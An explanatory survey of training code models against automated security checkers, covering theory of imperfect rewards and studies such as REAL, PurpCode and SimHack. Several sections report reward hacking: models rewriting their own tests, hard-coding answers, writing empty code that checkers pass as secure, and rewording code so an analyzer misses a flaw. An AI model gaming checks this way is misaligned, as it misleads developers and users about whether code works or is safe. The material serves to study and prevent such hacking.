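# Using automated attackers as a training signal for secure code generation

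## How code models are trained and how security flaws are found

Code models are large language models that write computer programs, usually from a description in ordinary language. Developers first train them on very large amounts of text and code, then on tasks where a computer can check the answer. For code, the check is mostly a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run the new code with known inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Code models often write code that works but has security flaws, such as letting a stranger read a customer database. Unit tests rarely catch these flaws.

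Researchers have therefore tried adding a security check to training. An automated tool or model, the *attacker*, looks for security flaws in the code that a model writes, and researchers use the results to train that model, the *trainee*. The trainee may learn to write safer code, or it may only learn to write code that this attacker does not flag. Telling these outcomes apart requires some knowledge of how flaws arise, how tools find them and how the attacker's results change the trainee.

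### A vulnerability, an exploit and a fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make the program do what its owner would not allow. An exploit is the concrete input, or series of steps, that does it. The textbook case is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and the careless way to build a query is to paste the user's text straight into the command. MITRE's *CWE-89* gives the example of a page where users search their own items. A user named wiley who types an ordinary item name gets that item back. But suppose wiley types `name' OR 'a'='a`. The quotation mark after "name" closes the text early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command:

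`... WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'name' OR 'a'='a'`

Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every row, and the page lists everybody's items. On database servers that accept several commands at once, a slightly longer string deletes the table.

The standard fix is the parameterized query, which OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* lists first among the defenses. The programmer writes the whole command in advance, with a question mark where the user's text will go, and passes the text separately. The database then treats the text as data whatever it contains, so if someone enters an attack string in a name field, the database just searches for that string as a name. Cruder fixes can make code safer but worse at its job. Stripping out every apostrophe, for instance, would reduce the risk, but MITRE points out that the program would then record a customer called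 O'Reilly under the wrong name.

The number 89 comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-developed catalogue of software and hardware weakness types maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. Each CWE entry describes a type of mistake, and a vulnerability is an instance of that mistake in a particular program. Most studies of secure code generation sort flaws by CWE number.

### Three families of attacker

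A static analyzer checks code against fixed rules without running it. For SQL injection, a rule might trace the user's text through the program and raise an alarm if the text reaches a query unprotected. The analyzer can also flag safe code. According to MITRE, these false alarms happen when the analyzer does not recognize that the program already validates its input. It can also miss a flaw, for example when the program reaches the database through a custom function or an outside library that the rules do not cover. An attacker's *miss rate* is the share of flawed programs that it passes as clean.

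A single rule can both miss flawed programs and flag safe ones. In *CWEVAL*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) examined a rule in CodeQL, GitHub's static analyzer, that looks for programs that don't properly check a web address before sending a visitor there. The rule identifies a bad check by certain Python constructions, such as testing how the address begins or ends. It caught two flawed programs, missed two others that were just as insecure but written slightly differently, and flagged a safe one. A rewrite that stops the attacker from reporting a flaw without fixing it is an *evasion*, whether or not the model intends it. As the CodeQL example shows, a slight change in how the code is written can be enough.

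Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *BaxBench* that static analysis can reason about every path through a program, while a test run covers only the paths its inputs reach. But they also cite studies in which detection rates varied widely by language and framework, and static analysis missed whole classes of flaw.

A learned detector is a model trained on examples of flawed and sound code to classify a new program from its text. Nobody has to write rules for it, so it can in principle detect flaws that no rule describes, and it can classify fragments that would not run. However, its predictions depend on whatever features of the text went along with flaws in its training examples, and some of those, such as a naming style or a familiar function, may have no bearing on whether an exploit would work. As a result, the detector raises false alarms on safe code that resembles the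 flawed examples and misses known flaws written in unfamiliar ways. The prediction alone also gives a person no rule or working attack to check.

An execution-based attacker runs the program on hostile inputs and checks what happens. Some use exploits that an expert wrote for the task. Fuzzers instead generate large numbers of varied inputs automatically and check for crashes, hangs and other misbehavior. A successful exploit shows that the program did something it should not do, so *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) describes exploits as having no false positives. That holds only if the exploit itself is sound, so the paper's own system, which uses language models to write exploits, accepts one only after it has flagged a vulnerable version of a program and cleared a patched one.

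When an execution-based attacker finds no flaw, this shows only that the inputs it tried did no visible harm. Von Arx and colleagues had their system write new exploits for tasks that already had expert-written ones. The new exploits matched or outdid the old ones and lowered the estimate of how secure the programs were, because they caught flaws the experts had missed.

An attacker can also miss flaws if it checks only a program's output. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two programs that receive the same hostile file path. Both return nothing and exit normally, but the execution record shows that one rejected the path at once, while the other tried to open the file and only then failed. *DUALGAUGE* has a language model read that record and give the verdict. This catches such flaws but brings back some of the errors of a learned detector.

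### Reward and filter

Reinforcement learning can use an attacker's verdict as a *reward*, a score that the model is trained to raise. For each task, the model writes several programs, a checker scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring programs more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used algorithm of this type, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for mathematical reasoning.

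GRPO grades on a curve. If the model writes G programs with scores r₁ to r_G, program i receives the "advantage"

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose eight programs each score 1 if they pass the unit tests and the attacker finds no flaw, and 0 otherwise. If two programs score 1, the mean is 0.25, so those two get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six get about −0.6. The update makes the model more likely to generate the first two and less likely to generate the rest. A cap limits how much any one update can change the model, and a penalty discourages it from moving far from its starting point.

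*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that GRPO in its usual form gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a program the same advantage. The update therefore doesn't indicate which line held the flaw. If all eight programs score the same, every advantage is zero and the trainee learns nothing from the task, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out for groups where every sample succeeds or none does. This happens when the attacker misses the flaw in all eight programs. A program gets the largest advantage, about +2.6, when it is the only one of the eight to score 1. If it scored 1 only because the attacker missed its flaw, the update reinforces the flawed program as strongly as it would have reinforced a real repair.

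Training of this kind may repeat the same few tasks hundreds or thousands of times, so such errors can add up. Lambert is not very worried about this for mathematics and code with unit tests, where most developers use the check directly because the models are "robust to over-optimization". *Reward over-optimization* means that the training score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. It is far from obvious that this robustness extends to security checks, because a unit test compares an answer with a known right one, while a security check looks for a flaw that may be absent or merely hidden.

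The alternative is to use the attacker as a *filter* that decides which outputs to keep. In the simplest version, best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and the user receives the one that scores best. The model does not change, so a missed flaw harms whoever gets that program but does not affect what the model writes later.

Filtering can also select training data. In rejection sampling, developers generate many answers per task (10 to 30 or more in successful cases, by Lambert's account), keep the top ones and fine-tune the model on them. If the filter misses a flaw, the model is trained to reproduce it. As a control, Lambert recommends training a second copy on answers picked at random from the same pool. If the model trained on the selected answers does no better than this copy, the filter didn't help, and any improvement came from the extra training.

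Developers can also build preference pairs by matching a program that passed with one that failed on the same task. Training then raises the probability of the passing program relative to the failing one. False alarms do harm as well as misses, because a safe program that the attacker wrongly flagged becomes the example to avoid. All of these methods use the attacker to judge which code is good, but they differ in how often they run it and in how much its mistakes affect the trained model.

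### Testing function and security on the same program

For years researchers used one set of tasks to test whether a model's code worked and another to test whether it was secure. The tests of function tend to be algorithmic puzzles that involve no files, passwords or databases, so they leave little room for security flaws. The tests of security often did not check whether the code did anything useful. Peng and colleagues observe that even a program that does nothing can count as secure on such a task.

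The CWEval benchmark tests the same program for both functionality and security. It has 119 tasks covering 31 CWE types in five programming languages. The task descriptions specify exactly what the code should do but don't hint that security matters, because a user who knows little about security wouldn't either. The security tests check outcomes, such as whether the program finishes in reasonable time, reads memory it should not, or leaves the data intact. Every task has two kinds of reference solution: one that passes every test, to show that a safe answer exists, and one that works but fails a security test, to show that the task allows a real security mistake.

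The main measure is the *functional-and-secure rate*, the share of outputs that both do the task and pass the security check. CWEval also reports the chance that at least one of ten or fifty attempts does both, which is the best result a perfect filter could achieve by choosing among them. A real attacker used as the filter would make mistakes and do worse. For GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the rate was 44.5% with one attempt, 60.3% with ten and 67.7% with fifty.

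Separate tests of security and function can be badly misleading, as Peng and colleagues found when they re-examined SafeCoder, a method of fine-tuning models to write secure code. In SafeCoder's own evaluation, which used separate benchmarks, fine-tuning made the open model CodeLlama-7B write much more secure code with no loss of function. On CWEval, however, fine-tuning lowered the chance of at least one working program in ten attempts from 68.8% to 33.8%, and the chance of at least one that was both working and secure from 40.7% to 18.3%. Among single attempts that worked, the secure share rose only from about 45% to 48%. The result concerns one small model, and Peng and colleagues suspect that it had learned to avoid writing security-sensitive code altogether.

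BaxBench applies the same principle to larger programs. Vero and colleagues wrote 28 scenarios for web backends, the programs that run on a site's server and answer requests from users, and asked models to implement each one in 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. Functional tests check each backend's replies, and then expert-written exploits attack it. Some exploits only send requests, as an outsider could, while others also check the database for unprotected passwords. Because the tests and exploits act on the running program, they work on any implementation in any language. Exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs from each model. Vero and colleagues describe the resulting security scores as upper bounds, since a program that withstood every exploit may still have a flaw that none of them targeted.

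The same caution applies to an attacker's verdict during training. A clean verdict can mean that the code is safe, that the attacker missed a flaw, or that the code does nothing, like a search page that never queries the database and so has no query to inject into. When training against an attacker makes clean verdicts more common, any of the three could be the reason. Functional tests on the same program expose code that does nothing. Separating safe code from missed flaws is harder and requires a *held-out examiner*, a security check that played no part in training or selection, though it has a miss rate of its own.

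## What theory says a fixed attacker can teach

A fixed attacker makes the same mistakes at the end of training as at the start. Using it as a filter is simpler than using it as a reward, and provides a baseline for comparison.

### What a filter lets through

Let p be the share of flawed programs in the trainee's output, m the attacker's miss rate, and f its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of safe programs that it flags. A fraction pm of all programs is flawed and passes, and a fraction (1−p)(1−f) is safe and passes. The flawed share of what gets through is therefore

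pm / (pm + (1−p)(1−f))

If 40 of 100 programs are flawed, an attacker that misses 20% of flawed programs and flags 10% of safe ones will pass 8 flawed programs and 54 safe ones. Filtering therefore reduces the flawed share from 40% to about 13% (8 of 62). The filter helps as long as a flawed program is less likely to pass than a safe one, or m < 1 − f, where m is the fraction of flawed programs missed and f is the fraction of safe programs flagged.

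Filtering with the same attacker works much less well on tasks that the trainee usually gets wrong. If 95 of the 100 programs are flawed, 19 flawed programs pass along with 4 or 5 safe ones, so about 81% of the code that passes is flawed. Generating more programs does not help, because each new program that passes is just as likely to be flawed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work that found the same limit when programs are resampled until one passes unit tests, however large the computing budget.

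Running the same deterministic attacker a second time removes nothing, since the 8 flawed programs that passed once will pass again. A different attacker with the same error rates, but whose errors are independent of the first attacker's, would on average pass 1.6 of the 8 flawed programs and 48.6 of the 54 safe ones, lowering the flawed share to about 3%.

Two real attackers are unlikely to be that independent, because they may share rules or training data and some flaws are hard for any tool to find. If the second attacker misses half of the 8 flawed programs instead of a fifth, the flawed share is about 8%. If it misses all 8 and still raises false alarms, the second check increases the share slightly, to 14%, because it removes only safe code.

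Correlation of this kind can be strong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect reward checkers, reports one study in which nine leading language models acting as judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) compared five kinds of checker error under the same correction method. The risk among selected answers was highest when two checkers made correlated mistakes (10.9%, compared with 8.4% for symmetric errors).

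### What a pass/fail reward converges to

For reinforcement learning, theorists usually study an objective that subtracts a penalty like GRPO's from the average reward:

maximize E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained model, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over programs has moved from the original one. The number β sets the price of moving. If training could set the probability of every program y freely, the best solution would be

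π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If the reward is 1 for a clean verdict and 0 otherwise, the formula multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same number, whether the program is safe or has a flaw the attacker missed. In the example above, the ratio of 54 safe programs to 8 missed flaws stays the same, and only the flagged programs become rarer. At β = 0.5, 92% of the trainee's programs pass, and 18% of all its programs are flawed. At β = 0.2, over 99% pass and 13.2% are flawed. As β approaches zero, the flawed share approaches the 12.9% from the filter.

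Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this limit the "filtered model" and shows that, of all models whose output always passes, it is the closest to the starting model. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that GRPO with a pass/fail reward and a KL penalty raises the pass probability above the starting model's. Neither result requires the checker to be accurate, so both apply to a security attacker that misses some vulnerabilities.

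In this idealization, then, training against an attacker has the same effect as filtering, and favors evasion no more than repair. But the attacker does miss a growing share of the flawed programs the trainee still writes: 20% at the start, 65% at β = 0.5 and 97% at β = 0.2. This happens because the flaws it can catch become rare and mostly the others remain, not because the trainee has learned a new way to evade it. A rising miss rate during training is therefore not evidence of evasion by itself.

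The floor of 13% exists because the attacker's misses are fixed. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze the opposite case, in which the checker's errors are like coin flips, drawn afresh for every program. They summarize the checker by J, the chance that a good answer passes minus the chance that a bad one does. In their model of GRPO without a KL penalty, the share p of bad answers to a task changes at the rate

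dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1−p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards. If J is positive, bad answers die out, and noise only slows this down. If J is negative, they take over. Experiments on Python tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model and artificial noise showed the predicted switch at J = 0.

The attacker in the example has a J of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which looks comfortably high. If its errors are random, every kind of flawed program passes only 20% of the time, while safe code passes 90% of the time, so training favors safe code. If its errors follow fixed rules, some flawed programs pass every time, and training does not discourage them. Two attackers with the same error rates can therefore lead to flaw rates of 0% and 13%.

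### How evasion can outgrow repair

Real training departs from the idealization, and some departures allow missed flaws to grow faster than safe code.

One is a weak or absent penalty. Dymetman points out that without a penalty, a model that writes only code with flaws the attacker misses gets the same perfect score of 1 as a model that writes only safe code. The outcome then depends on the starting point and the training algorithm. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, one approach to a task eventually crowds out the rest, and among the good approaches, the one most probable at the start wins. With a fixed attacker, every approach that passes counts as good. So if a task's most common passing solution at the start contains a missed flaw, the model would end up writing almost nothing but flawed code for that task, while for many other tasks it would stop producing missed flaws altogether.

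A small penalty may not prevent this, because a real model cannot represent every distribution. Dymetman trained a toy model on three-token sequences, and the model could look back only one token. Nine of the 27 possible sequences passed the check, and the filtered model would have spread its probability over all nine. At β = 0.1, the toy model put 97% of its probability on one of them.

Evasion can also grow if flawed code earns the functional part of the reward more easily than safe code. Suppose programs must also pass unit tests, and safe programs fail more often because their extra input checks sometimes reject valid data. If half of the 54 safe programs and 90% of the 8 programs with missed flaws pass the tests, the flawed share of the rewarded code is 21% instead of 13%. A graded reward can be much worse, since the formula turns a difference in reward into an exponential difference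 in probability. Say the reward includes a speed bonus, and programs with missed flaws earn 0.3 more than safe ones because they skip the checks. At β = 0.1, their weight relative to safe code grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, and they make up 75% of the passing code.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies models that learn to flatter their users, and gives a general condition for when training makes a behavior more common. The average of exp(r/β) must be higher among answers that show the behavior than among answers that don't, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Comparing average rewards is not enough, because a few very highly rewarded answers can dominate the exponential average. Weakening the penalty can even reverse whether training makes the behavior more or less common.

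In the extreme case, the model cannot solve the task honestly. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast code for graphics processors. A small model often copied the reference implementation it was meant to improve on. When it failed to write anything correct of its own, these copies were probably the only programs with a positive reward, and GRPO's normalization reinforced them disproportionately. Moving to a stronger model helped, but that model also found shortcuts, so the developers added stricter format checks.

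Generalization is the last way that real training departs from the formula. The formula adjusts the probability of each program separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them, so rewarding one program also changes the probability of similar programs on other tasks. If the attacker misses a flaw whenever the code follows a certain pattern, a few rewarded examples may teach the trainee that pattern. Rewards may also teach it a safe practice, such as using parameterized queries. We can't tell from the idealized optimum which would spread faster.

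### Goodhart's law and over-optimization

The older theory of imperfect rewards starts from Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quantified this effect with measured curves. Because human judgments were too expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, then optimized a language model against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

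The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the imitation's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula on data up to n = 1,000 and found that it held up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings.

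They also asked what kind of error could produce such a fall. The true score declines only if the imitation has errors that the model can learn to exploit. If the imitation's score were the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, some of the optimization would go into selecting lucky noise. The true score would then rise less than the imitation's score suggested, but it would never fall. The pass/fail optimum described above doesn't get worse either, since the flawed share drops steadily from 40% to 13%.

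The same curves also appear without a separately trained reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, with quality judged by GPT-4.

What this work did not settle was how far one can safely optimize with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer for rewards learned from M comparisons between answers, when the trained model may move a KL distance of at most K. The achievable true gain grows roughly as

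√min(log M, K)

Raising K beyond about log M brings no more true gain and risks over-optimization. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Results from experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the formula closely. A learned detector may face a similar limit, since it also learns from finitely many examples, but the theorem covers comparisons between answers, not labels on code. The theorem also does not apply to a static analyzer's hand-written rules.

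### When reward hacking sets in during code training

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. In recent experiments with pass/fail checkers, it came to dominate some training runs and never appeared in others, and the checker's error rate was a poor predictor of which would happen.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted fixed blind spots in a checker for sums of long decimal numbers, where the right answer is always known. Random errors mostly slowed training. The team then made the checker accept every answer containing a certain word. Gupta and Joshi put accuracy at 64% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", against 86% with a correct checker. The model added "Certainly" and still did the sum properly, but when the word was "python" it wrote something that looked like a program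 and made up the output.

Egashira and colleagues trace the difference to how common the rewarded pattern is at the start and whether answers containing it tend to be right. Rewarded patterns that accompany wrong answers cause collapse if they start out common and tend to die out if they start out rare. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a range around the right one. Limiting the range to one side of the right answer made the results worse, even though the checker accepted fewer wrong answers. These blind spots are artificial and very easy to exploit, since a single word earned full marks.

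Zhang studied naturally occurring errors by training small models without a KL penalty on 250 Python tasks. The reward came from either the original tests (weak), about three per task, or roughly a hundred automatically generated ones (strong). The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. Inspection found that close to half of the programs that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones were actually wrong. In 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the weak tests, every program that passed them failed the strong ones, so all the positive advantage went to such programs.

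Even so, the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400 training steps, or in a continuation to 800. On new tasks, the models trained on weak tests did only 0.2 points worse, and a difference of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. These results are close to what theory predicts for the idealized optimum, although training included no penalty to enforce it. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang does not claim that the result holds for larger models or longer runs.

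Hacking did take over in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems. In most runs, the model could earn full reward by writing its own test function, which the checker then ran. In the others, it only had to pass the examples shown in the task. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled programs are hacks. The default KL penalty was tiny (β = 0.001).

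The two studies differ in whether the same exploit works across tasks, and that difference probably matters a great deal. Zhang's wrong programs were specific to their tasks, and on the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. A model that rewrites the tests can use the same trick on every problem, while a correct solution has to be found anew each time. In the runs with visible examples, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass were fairly common at first and hard-coded answers were much rarer, yet the hard-coded answers came to dominate. If reuse is the explanation, the worst blind spot in a security attacker is one that a single coding habit can exploit on many tasks. The CodeQL rule that depends on how a program words its check of a web address could be an example. A flaw that the attacker misses in only one unusual program would matter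 less.

Deng and colleagues also found that the initial hacking rate does not determine when hacks overrun a model. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to be overrun. Sampling more programs per task made this happen earlier, presumably because rare hacks then turn up sooner. Putting easy tasks first had the same effect, perhaps because the hard tasks then come together at the end, when few honest solutions compete with the hacks.

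Chance also plays a large part. Five real runs of a training setup predicted the median onset of five others with an average error of 24%. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model had an error of 11%. Task orders chosen using the simulator delayed the onset by an average of 97% compared with four standard orders, but the loophole remained. All the runs used Qwen3 models, and 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey also used a Qwen model. One Llama model in that survey resisted hacking even after training on examples that included it.

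Hacking can return after an early decline. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models that could rewrite their tests tried to do so within the first ten steps, but mostly wrote tests that their own code failed. They went back to solving the problems, then later returned to hacking with a method that worked. The visible reward doesn't reveal this change, because it rises whether models solve the problems or hack successfully. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which tracked the true reward separately, that reward stopped rising in some models and fell in others just as the cheating began.

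## Training against checkers that read the code

Static analyzers and learned detectors are the easiest attackers to build into training because they don't run the model's code or require an exploit for each task. But they check only the program's text, so a nearly empty program can pass. Researchers have dealt with this problem in several ways, and they differ in whether they tested the trained model with the same tool they used to train it.

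### Static analyzers as a reward

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training Qwen2.5-Coder, an open code model from Alibaba, in versions with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The method, REAL, averages the share of unit tests a program passes with a second reward, which is 1 if a static analyzer finds no flaws and 0 otherwise. Code that does not run gets −1. A flawed program that passes every test therefore scores 0.5, as does a clean program that runs but fails every test.

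The team wrote its own analyzer after finding CodeQL ineffective on its tasks. It covers 18 CWE types and mostly traces whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation. It is designed to risk false alarms rather than miss flaws. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of test tasks. SecCodePLT+ has 164 tasks covering many types of flaw, and SafeSQL has 85 tasks about SQL injection. "Clean" means the analyzer found nothing.

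| Reward | SecCodePLT+: works / clean / both | SafeSQL: works / clean / both |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30% / 39% / 11% | 65% / 88% / 59% |
| Unit tests only | 78% / 35% / 29% | 87% / 6% / 4% |
| Analyzer only | 34% / 84% / 29% | 64% / 100% / 64% |
| Both, averaged | 76% / 83% / 62% | 86% / 100% / 86% |

In the second row, training on unit tests alone made the SQL code work more often, but the clean share fell from 88% to 6%, so leaving security out of the reward can make code less secure. The combined reward gave up very little on either measure and beat a version that used security unit tests instead of the analyzer.

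However, the analyzer that supplied the reward also graded the test, so a clean rate of 100% on SafeSQL means only that this analyzer found nothing to flag. An example from the smallest model gives some direct evidence of real repair. The model first pasted user input into the query, later switched to parameterized queries, and finally also converted the inputs to the right type. But when Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the safe reference solutions from SecCodePLT+, the analyzer passed only 51% of its output. Either that model didn't learn the safe practices, or the analyzer flags a lot of safe code. If the analyzer does flag a lot of safe code, part of REAL's lead would come from learning a style that this analyzer accepts.

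Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) used several checkers in *PurpCode*, a method they developed for an Amazon contest in which five university teams attacked coding assistants trained by five other teams. In PurpCode's own training, the attacker was CodeGuru, Amazon's static analyzer. In the first stage, the model was given the relevant security rules and wrote answers, and the developers fine-tuned it on the answers that passed their checks. The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO on a mixture of security tasks, ordinary coding tasks with unit tests, malicious requests and harmless questions about security. The results below are for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

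| Test | Examiner | Start | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CWEval, Python tasks | Function and security tests | 48% | 52% | 52% |

CodeGuru supplied the reward, so the first row is not independent evidence. CodeQL played no part in the reward, although the team had used it to label the flawed code it built its tasks from. The jump to 98.4% suggests that the training carried over to another tool, but CodeLMSec does not check whether the code works. SafeCoder, the earlier fine-tuning method, scored 97.9% on it in the same comparison while answering only 26% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. PurpCode answered 98% of those requests, so refusals do not explain its score.

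CWEval is the only one of the three benchmarks that requires working code, and the reinforcement learning stage made no difference on it. The gain over the starting model is four points, or about one task, since CWEval has roughly two dozen tasks per language. With so few tasks, a moderate improvement could go undetected, but the results give no support for a large one.

A much smaller pilot shows how a security reward can have no effect. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competitive programming problems. Functionality made up 60% of the reward, with partial credit for valid syntax, for running without errors and for printing anything at all. The other 40% came from Bandit, a static analyzer for Python. On the 20 test prompts, every version of the model, including the one without reinforcement learning, wrote only code that Bandit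 passed, so the security term was the same for all of them. The best version passed at least one unit test on only one prompt.

The pilot used Bandit both to compute the reward and to evaluate the results, so it cannot show whether such a reward makes code safer. The preliminary survey of larger models is more informative. StarCoder2-7B had the highest clean rate, 99.7%, but only 20% of its programs were valid Python and 1.3% passed all their tests. The most capable model, DeepSeek-6.7B, had the lowest clean rate, 96.3%.

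### Why authors add terms against empty code

In early REAL experiments that rewarded only code quality, the trainee learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments. Liu and colleagues' model also learned to exploit the fact that "generating no code is always 'secure.'" A better attacker would not have helped, because empty code has no flaws to find. This shortcut is also easy to learn because the same output works on every task. The same property seemed to let test-rewriting take over in Deng and colleagues' experiments.

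Unit tests are the most direct remedy, but somebody has to write them for every task, and PurpCode's security tasks had none. The model received a reward of 1 for code that CodeGuru passed, 0 for code it flagged, and 0.8 for a refusal without code, because the model also had to learn to refuse malicious requests. With these rewards, refusing earns more on average than writing code with less than an 80% chance of passing. This could have trained the model to refuse too often, but it answered more harmless requests after training than before, probably because the training mixture also included ordinary coding tasks and security questions, where refusing earned nothing. Still, requiring the model to write some code is a weak condition, since the code need not do what the user asked.

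### Static analyzers that select or build training data

An analyzer can also sort or correct the examples before training starts. ProSec, a 2024 method, generates coding tasks likely to lead to particular weaknesses and samples flawed, repaired and normal code from the model itself. It then trains the model to prefer the repaired code to the flawed code, and uses the normal code to limit the damage to the model's other abilities.

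Two later groups tested ProSec against their own methods and got opposite results. Liu and colleagues found that it raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the Python part of CWEval from 48% to 56%. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* that it lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coder's score on a similar measure, covering all five languages, from 32.9% to 25.0%. CWEval appeared after ProSec, so it was an independent test in both cases. The models and languages differed, and Wu's group had to reproduce ProSec's training for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the disagreement may have little to do with ProSec's basic idea.

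*HexaCoder* (Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues, 2024) addressed the shortage of matched flawed and repaired programs by generating them. CodeQL finds flaws in code written by several models, and a stronger language model repairs them using CodeQL's report. A model is then trained on the resulting pairs. When it later writes a program, it chooses the libraries before writing the main code, so that an insecure default library doesn't constrain what it writes. According to the review *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), HexaCoder reduced the number of vulnerable programs by up to 85% while the code kept working. If CodeQL was also used to count the vulnerable programs, that figure partly measures agreement with the tool that built the data. Li (2025) used both CodeQL and SonarQube to check synthetic examples written from CWE descriptions. Using both should help to the extent that they miss different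 flaws.

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what the analyzer contributes. GPT-4o wrote about 10,000 pairs of insecure and supposedly secure Python programs, but CodeQL and Bandit found problems in 37.4% of the supposedly secure ones. After GPT-4o revised its code once using their reports, the figure fell to 12.7%. Before training on either version of the data, a StarCoder2 model with 7 billion parameters wrote insecure code on 56.3% of the samples in one benchmark. Training on the unrevised data lowered that rate to 30.7%, and training on the revised data instead lowered it to 11.4%.

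Deleting the remaining flagged examples made almost no difference (11.7%). Here the analyzers were much more useful for guiding repairs than for filtering examples. Two more rounds of revision lowered the share of flagged examples to 9.4%, but GPT-4o began to overcomplicate its code, and models trained on the resulting examples were slightly worse at both security and ordinary programming.

Localized preference optimization raises the probability of the secure version of a program relative to the insecure one only at the tokens where they differ. On the remaining tokens, the model learns to imitate the secure version. Standard preference training compares the whole programs, even though they may differ in only a few places. Without localization, 32.0% of the samples were insecure. Without the imitation term, 8.0% were, but the share of ordinary coding tasks solved fell from 38.9% to 27.4%,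 below the untrained model's 33.2%. The model had drifted toward incoherent or unparseable code, which analyzers can mistake for secure code.

In another test, the researchers removed from the training data every weakness type that appeared in two of the benchmarks. The insecure rate on the first benchmark rose only from 11.4% to 16.6%, so most of the improvement did not depend on having seen the same type of flaw. But CodeQL and Bandit graded all these results too, and a habit of avoiding their warnings without making the code safer might spread across weakness types just as easily as a safe practice. In an independent test, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its functional-and-secure rate on CWEval's C and C++ tasks fell from 28.9% to 23.1%. This was a hard test of transfer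 because the method's training data is all Python.

### SecCoderX: a learned detector as the reward

Wu and colleagues give three reasons for replacing static analyzers in reinforcement learning: the analyzers cover only some weaknesses and languages, they are slow, and many need code that compiles. Slowness is not a decisive objection, since Liu and colleagues got CodeGuru to check thousands of programs in under a minute by submitting them in batches. Limited coverage is a stronger one. Wu and colleagues' method, SecCoderX, gets both its tasks and its attacker from datasets of known vulnerabilities.

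The tasks start from real flawed code labeled with a CWE type. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests several software projects where such code might appear. A careless database query, for instance, could belong to a login service or a reporting tool. The developers then pick one of five programming languages at random and have a model write a realistic request likely to lead to code with the same weakness. This produced 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWE types.

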